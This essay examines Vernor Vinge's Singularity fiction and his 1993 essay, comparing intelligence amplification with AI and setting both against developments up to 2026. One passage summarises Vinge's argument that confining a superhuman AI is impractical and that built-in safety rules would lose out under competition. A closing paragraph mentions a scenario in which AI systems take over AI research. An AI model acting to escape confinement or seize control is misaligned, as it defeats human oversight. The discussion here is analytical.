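The Alexandrian places some forms of superhuman intelligence in the Beyond as well. Vinge rules them out there in his Lightspeed interview, and his version suits its purpose better, since it gives him an entire region for starships and galactic trade without characters too intelligent for him to write. In the same interview he calls the Zones a "magical assumption". They have no basis in known physics, and he chose them to get around the limits that the Singularity seemed to impose on writers. Olson finds a hint in a later novel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, that the limit on computation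 is fundamental and the speed limit follows from it. This makes the assumption more consistent but no more likely to be true.

Hamid Thompson, the hero of "The Blabber", lives on a human colony just inside the Slow Zone, near enough to the Beyond that the colonists get visitors from it and know what they are missing. Hamid entertains tourists who come to see how primitives live, until more threatening visitors take an interest in his pet. The pet, which looks like a cross between a dog and a seal, turns out to belong to a species called the Tines. A single Tine is an animal, but a pack of a few makes one person. Vinge said he created the Tines because group minds in fiction usually had huge numbers of members and he wanted to try one with four or five, not to solve a problem, as he had with the Zones.

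According to Kirkus Reviews, Vinge recalls in the collection that he learned to "turn extrapolations sideways" while writing "The Blabber". The review wrongly places the resulting Zones in the series about bobbles, but the phrase agrees with what Vinge said later. An extrapolation normally runs forward in time, from slow ships to fast ones and then to superhuman minds, but in the Zones these stages exist side by side in space. Vinge told Lightspeed that otherwise he could have had them all only "as a progression in time". A civilization that moves outwards goes through its future as it travels. Olson writes that colonies usually spread through the Beyond until some enter the Transcend and either become gods or are absorbed by one. These gods can't enter the Beyond in person, so the physics of the setting keeps superhumans offstage, as the afterword advises.

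Vinge also saw a resemblance between the Singularity and Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers find no sign of other civilizations. He called them almost "the dual of each other", since one is a mystery about the near future and the other about distant space. The Zones would account for both, but in McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), he said the idea was "just a fiction to make these stories possible" and that he had no idea why we don't see aliens.

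### A mind improved in one direction

"Win a Nobel Prize!" (2000), a very short piece for the journal *Nature*, is set close to the present. A researcher is offered an engineered infection that would bring brilliance, but only of a narrow kind. The infection would produce an extreme version of a familiar type, the scientist who cares about nothing but the work, so Vinge doesn't have to imagine a mind better than ours in every way.

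In his 1993 essay, Vinge includes similar minds among the things that might be worse than extinction. He expected a world run by superhumans to have many uses for minds of about human ability, as parts of machines or of larger minds. Some might be very like people, but with "a onesidedness, a dedication that would put them in a mental hospital in our ...". They might be the closest thing to humans left.

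The essay's specialists are artificial and serve superhuman masters, whereas the story's researcher is a living person and the technology requires no superhuman mind. This makes the danger more immediate in the story, since an ambitious employer and an ambitious scientist would be enough to bring it about. Vinge had already used a similar infection in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), where the villains turn captives into obsessive experts and rule through them. The story replaces force with a more respectable inducement, a prize, which some scientists would presumably accept.

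### Plot devices and forecasts

The remaining stories have less to do with greater minds. "The Accomplice" (1967) is about a film made by computer, and Olson knows of no earlier story that seriously considered computer animation. He thinks Vinge's main mistake was to make the first such film *The Lord of the Rings*, when television commercials were a likelier start. This is ordinary forecasting, in which the writer predicts the invention but gets the details wrong, and readers can check both afterwards. "The Science Fair" and "Gemstone" are about aliens. "The Barbarian Princess" is an adventure on a planet with few metals, though Olson says the novel Vinge built around it eventually uses the Singularity to explain its young genius. "Fast Times at Fairmont High" takes place just before the Singularity, which fits the afterword's remark that the best writers can do is "creep up on the Singularity,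 and hang ten at its edge".

All these devices may reflect only the needs of a good plot. Readers want characters they can care about, so a writer would have reason to keep superhuman minds in the background even if they were perfectly intelligible. Vinge gave Blaschke this reason when he said it was sad to lose his interstellar empires to a later era, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human". Other writers' habits fit the same explanation. SF Encyclopedia lists several ways they avoid portraying such minds directly, including showing the change through animals or people it has passed by, stopping before it happens, and giving a superhuman society a few untypical members whom readers can like. That so many writers do this is good evidence that novelists face a real problem, but much weaker evidence that forecasters face it too.

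Vinge did admire Charles Stross for going further in *Accelerando*, which follows events from the 2010s to the 2070s. He called it probably the most courageous walk into the Singularity, but added that by the time the book reached the 2070s, Stross no longer seriously claimed to be describing what such a world would be like.

We also risk counting every story as support for Vinge's idea. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* includes the remark that an author who leaves the Singularity out must justify its absence and so is "still writing about the singularity". That may fairly describe how Vinge worked after 1983. As a general rule, though, it would make any novel with spaceships and human pilots evidence for his idea, even if its author had never heard of it.

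Some of the devices are nevertheless real possibilities. In 2009 Vinge amended his prediction, calling the Singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war. He also thought that writers and planners who expect a particular future should work out a plausible alternative, as he did in his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He first says there that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term planning impractical, and then turns to the case where it never comes. He told Lightspeed that this talk was the background to *A Deepness in the Sky*.

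That novel takes place in the Slow Zone, where physics forbids superhuman machines, but Vinge had a second explanation that doesn't depend on invented physics. In a later addition to the 1993 essay, he wrote that the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might never learn to organize enough software. He proposed a half-joking law that the best possible software performance grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would then improve by the same fixed amount every two years, and runaway improvement would never start. With either explanation, a novelist can write about the same galaxy of human traders in slow ships. The Zones are no help in forecasting, but the software law could turn out to be true or false, and Vinge named progress on large software projects as one of the two most important trends to watch.

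## Intelligence amplification in the 1993 essay and in "Fast Times at Fairmont High"

Most of the older stories do not show greater-than-human minds directly. Intelligence amplification gave Vinge another option, because a mind that grows out of a human one must pass through early stages that a human writer can still describe. He argued for this route to superhuman intelligence in the 1993 essay. Eight years later he wrote "Fast Times at Fairmont High", about schoolchildren whose intelligence is already partly amplified.

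### The easier road

In the essay, Vinge turned to intelligence amplification after rejecting two proposals for controlling a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such a machine and examine its results before using them. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" and illustrated why with the prisoner whose masters think very slowly. The other proposal was to build in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous ones. He still thought people could influence how the change began, because small things can trigger an avalanche, but wrote that the right nudge may not be clear.

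Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) would be easier than AI because an AI project has to understand human minds and then build machines that reproduce them, while IA starts with a working mind, in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He also mentioned two conjectural precedents from biology. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutually beneficial partnerships between organisms are a great driving force in evolution.

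The argument shows that IA has a head start, but not that it can go further or reach superhuman intelligence first. A human brain has limits that a machine need not share, such as how fast it works and takes in information.

Vinge didn't want AI research to lose money, since he expected each field to help the other. He wanted researchers to recognize that work on networks and interfaces was just as profound, and he listed projects that computer science departments could start on:

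- **Human and computer teams** would take on problems that people usually leave to machines. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeated small improvements. A person with good displays and controls could add intuition.
- **Art** would combine the computer's ability to generate images with human taste.
- **Chess tournaments** would admit teams of a human and a computer. He hoped this would encourage IA research as admitting computers had encouraged AI.
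- **Mobile interfaces** would let people use computers and networks without sitting at a desk.
- **Decision support systems** would become more symmetrical, with the user guiding the program as much as the program informed the user.
- **Groupware**, software for teams, would make a group more effective than its members. Vinge suggested treating the group as a "combination organism" with its own rules of order, which might separate what each member knew from that member's ego.
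- **The Internet** would serve as a joint human and machine tool. He thought progress was fastest here and might lead to the Singularity before anything else did. System administrators, he believed, already depended on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to keep their computers from breaking under their own complexity.

Vinge also suggested biological projects. A direct link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places. If engineers wanted that capacity in addition to normal sight, the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was growing, so Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos. His earlier story "Bookworm, Run!" gave Norman a data link without addressing these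 difficulties.

### Why Vinge doubted that it was safer

Vinge had hoped to find "some clearly safer approaches" among these projects, since intelligence amplification at least lets people take part in the change. By the end he was sure only that the projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

Vinge's first worry was that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". He credits this point to one of his informal reviewers in the longer version of the essay but states it as his own in the lightly revised version. His second worry was that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought much of that deadliness was unnecessary in a world where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but an amplified human would still have the old instincts. Compared with a creature "with a kernel based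 on fang and talon", one designed from scratch might be much more benign.

Vinge gives a good reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would be safer if it had once been human, as people often assume. A new creature would lack our inherited aggression. But he says only that it might be kinder, and it would also lack our inherited affection unless its designers managed to supply some. He also didn't think that amplifying everyone at once would remove the danger. He noted that people could see even an Internet that woke up along with all of humankind as a nightmare.

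Vinge also saw a problem with the best outcome he could imagine, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. An immortal mind would have to keep growing, because one that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it was great enough, could have for the person it had originally been. This weakens the case for IA as a safeguard, because the successors might start as people who care about the rest of us and gradually stop.

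### An ordinary pupil in the 2020s

In the San Diego of "Fast Times at Fairmont High", people wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses that can overlay images on the real world. In *Synthetic Serendipity*, a 2004 story published in IEEE Spectrum and set in the same world, a boy gives a particular shrug and twitch, and the bushes around him appear to grow scaly tentacles. People who choose the same "consensus" imagery see the same things. Tiny network nodes scattered over the landscape relay messages and track where everything is. The school's front lawn has 247 of them, and the main expense is clearing away the dead ones.

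Juan Orozco, the hero of "Fast Times at Fairmont High", is in eighth grade. His father spent three years learning a programming system called Regna 5 and got about two years' pay from it before it became obsolete. His father now drifts around the house watching soap operas. Juan's mother makes a living from hundreds of small jobs, answering questions about San Diego County and guiding visitors around it, often for a few seconds at a time. Juan admires her but thinks the work is a dead end, and he is terrified of becoming like his father.

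The story takes place during the week of final exams. The mathematics exam has ten problems, most of them harder than those in the old Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult contest for American undergraduates. Juan gets four wrong, which Vinge presents as a respectable result for an average child with good software and the right practice. In another exam, teams may use any legal resource, but to pass they have to earn three times the tuition fee of every member. The pupils also take a test without networks or computers. One father opposes this test so strongly that he takes over his daughter's image in assembly to argue with the principal, who answers that people must be able to manage when systems fail.

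The plot centers on the "local" exam, in which pupils can use their own computers but must work together in person, without contact with the outside network. Juan's partner is Miri Gu, a clever and bossy girl who believes that a film studio has hidden the opening of its summer release in Torrey Pines, a park without a network. They take old military goggles and go there on a foggy night with Miri's grandfather William, who is recovering from Alzheimer's disease. In a canyon they find white mice living in tunnels, and a camera shows the mice gathered around a fire, one of them holding what looks like a spear.

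Miri thinks the scene is too much like a film poster to be real. William suspects that the mice escaped from a laboratory and are only slightly cleverer than ordinary ones, which might be enough to change the world. He catches four, then lets them go in a flying delivery box. Vinge doesn't reveal who was right.

### Bertie and the blue pills

Bertie Todd, Juan's best friend, attends the school remotely from near Chicago. He is poor at abstract problems but very good at getting answers out of other people, and he gets full marks in mathematics by breaking the rule against outside help. He arranged for Juan and Miri to work together, partly by posing as an old lady who gossips online with one of Miri's friends. When Juan displeases him, Bertie refuses to speak to him, sometimes for days.

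At the park, Bertie has a bag of experimental network nodes delivered to Juan. They are useful, but Bertie hasn't told Juan how to read their pictures, evidently so that Juan will have to break the exam rules and call him. Juan works out the format in seconds instead. Miri accuses him of cheating because she thinks nobody could do it that fast.

Juan's secret is a blue pill he takes every week. He had let Bertie see his data from a medical study, and Bertie offered it around as an anonymous challenge and came back with a drug made for Juan. The drug gives him a near-perfect memory for huge blocks of data. His clothes attach numbers to everything he sees, and he can tell the computer which earlier material to use by recalling a few of them. The drug would work on perhaps one person in a thousand. Juan sometimes goes blank for a moment and can't remember his own name, and he knows the drug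 might permanently damage his brain.

Miri asks whether Bertie is friends with Juan because he can use Juan as a tool. Juan objects that Bertie couldn't have known the drug would work. Then he realizes that Bertie may offer such drugs to many casual acquaintances and become close to the few who turn out to be valuable.

On the way to the park, Juan and Miri make a game of guessing what Bertie really is. Their suggestions include a brain in a bottle, an old Chinese war program that has become conscious, and the worldwide network, awake and superhuman. William hints at a simpler explanation for why Bertie pesters Miri, apparently that he likes her. Juan is sure that Bertie is an ordinary boy because he once spent most of a week visiting Bertie's home and meeting his parents, but he made that visit over the network, and people in their world fake images all the time.

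### The essay's projects in the story

Several of the essay's projects are recognizable in the novella, although this is an interpretation. The clothes and lenses let people use computers away from a desk, and the nodes extend the Internet into the landscape. The mathematics exam tests teams of a child and a computer. The exam that allows outside help is a little like the chess tournaments Vinge wanted, since it gives people a reason to get better at combining their abilities with those of machines. The shared imagery corresponds to the essay's project on art, although the pupils often use it for pranks.

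Juan's memory also resembles the essay's symmetrical decision support, because he directs the computer's search as well as receiving its results. The story's closest thing to the essay's "combination organism" is a committee that includes Bertie and poses as a single graduate student at MIT. Vinge had hoped that groupware would keep egos out of the work, but Bertie guards his contacts as if someone might steal them. The essay also warned that in politics such software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules, and Bertie has much the same power over his friends.

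The novella is less hopeful about the Internet than the 1993 essay, in which Vinge took the network's anarchy as evidence of its potential. In the story, two decades of hoaxes and film promotions have filled the network with false material, some of it more elaborate and consistent than serious databases. When Miri sees a mouse with a spear, she can therefore reasonably suspect an advertisement. Better access to information has made it harder to tell what is true, which counts against the essay's assumption that any improvement in access is in some sense a gain in intelligence.

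The school has no direct brain links and expels pupils for internal implants. Juan's pills are closer to the essay's biological route, and they raise the worry about an elite in a different form. Juan is hardly sinister, but the person who found him the drug is manipulative and may be doing the same for others. Competition isn't literally deadly here, but it leads a frightened boy to risk his brain without anyone forcing him. Vinge predicted in the essay that truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller and more elite part of humanity, and Juan has seen at home what happens to the rest. On the last page, his vocational exam is on Regna 5, which he learns in a couple of hours, and he has full marks by noon.

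In the story, the worry that a network could wake up appears only as the children's joke about Bertie. If the joke were true, he would be a superhuman in disguise, which is one of the devices Vinge recommended in the afterword to "Bookworm, Run!". Bertie's sulking makes it more likely that he is an ordinary clever boy, but nothing in the story rules out that the joke is true.

### Finney's objection

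Readers liked the setting. Dyer-Bennet (2002), in *Book Note*, wrote, "I want that world." The Alexandrian praised Vinge for working out what a whole society would do with technology barely more advanced than what existed at the time. In his April 2002 review, *Vinge's Fast Times*, Hal Finney wrote that the technology was the story's real appeal. He also reported that Vinge hoped to expand the story into a novel. Finney's source may have been Vinge's note to the story. The novel, *Rainbows End*, came out in 2006.

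Finney found the display technology convincing, but he didn't think the jump in the children's abilities followed from it. A lens's ability to show a pupil an answer doesn't explain how the pupil found that answer.

The children in "Fast Times at Fairmont High" have powerful software, lessons in how to use it and, in some exams, access to experts all over the world. The school mostly grades what they can do with all this help, so their results may have improved much more than their minds. Juan's unusual speed, however, comes from a drug.

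The mathematics exam is harder to explain. A Putnam problem usually calls for an idea, not just a long calculation. If the software supplies the idea, it must be close to AI, and it isn't clear why the pupil is needed. If the pupil supplies it, Finney's objection still applies. Vinge never shows a pupil solving one of the problems, so the reader can't tell which he had in mind.

### The two roads in December 2026

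So far, separate AI systems have made larger gains than amplified humans. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a human partner, a gold-medal score. Vinge had expected that AI researchers would first need to understand the mind. Instead, they trained large networks on enormous amounts of human writing and got abilities that nobody could fully explain. He was partly right that building on what humans had already achieved would be easier, but doing so produced separate AI systems rather than amplified humans.

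Vinge's chess teams did appear. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in 1998 in which each could consult a computer, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. As the programs improved, the human had less and less to add. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found something similar in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to improve on the better partner's result when that partner was the human, and to fall short of it when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who direct today's much stronger systems, a practice that would also count as IA under Vinge's broad definition. Brain links and displays have advanced more slowly. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its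 first patient had controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, far below Vinge's 100. The glasses that Meta began selling in September 2025 show a small image in one lens and do not transform the wearer's view of the street.

Vinge's dates have held up better than his choice of intelligence amplification as the route to superhuman intelligence. His predicted window runs until 2030, and some forecasters expect superhuman AI before then, though others expect it later. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which it arrives by the end of 2027, after AI systems take over AI research. If something like this scenario happens, Vinge will have been right about the timing, but people will have had a smaller part in the change than he hoped.
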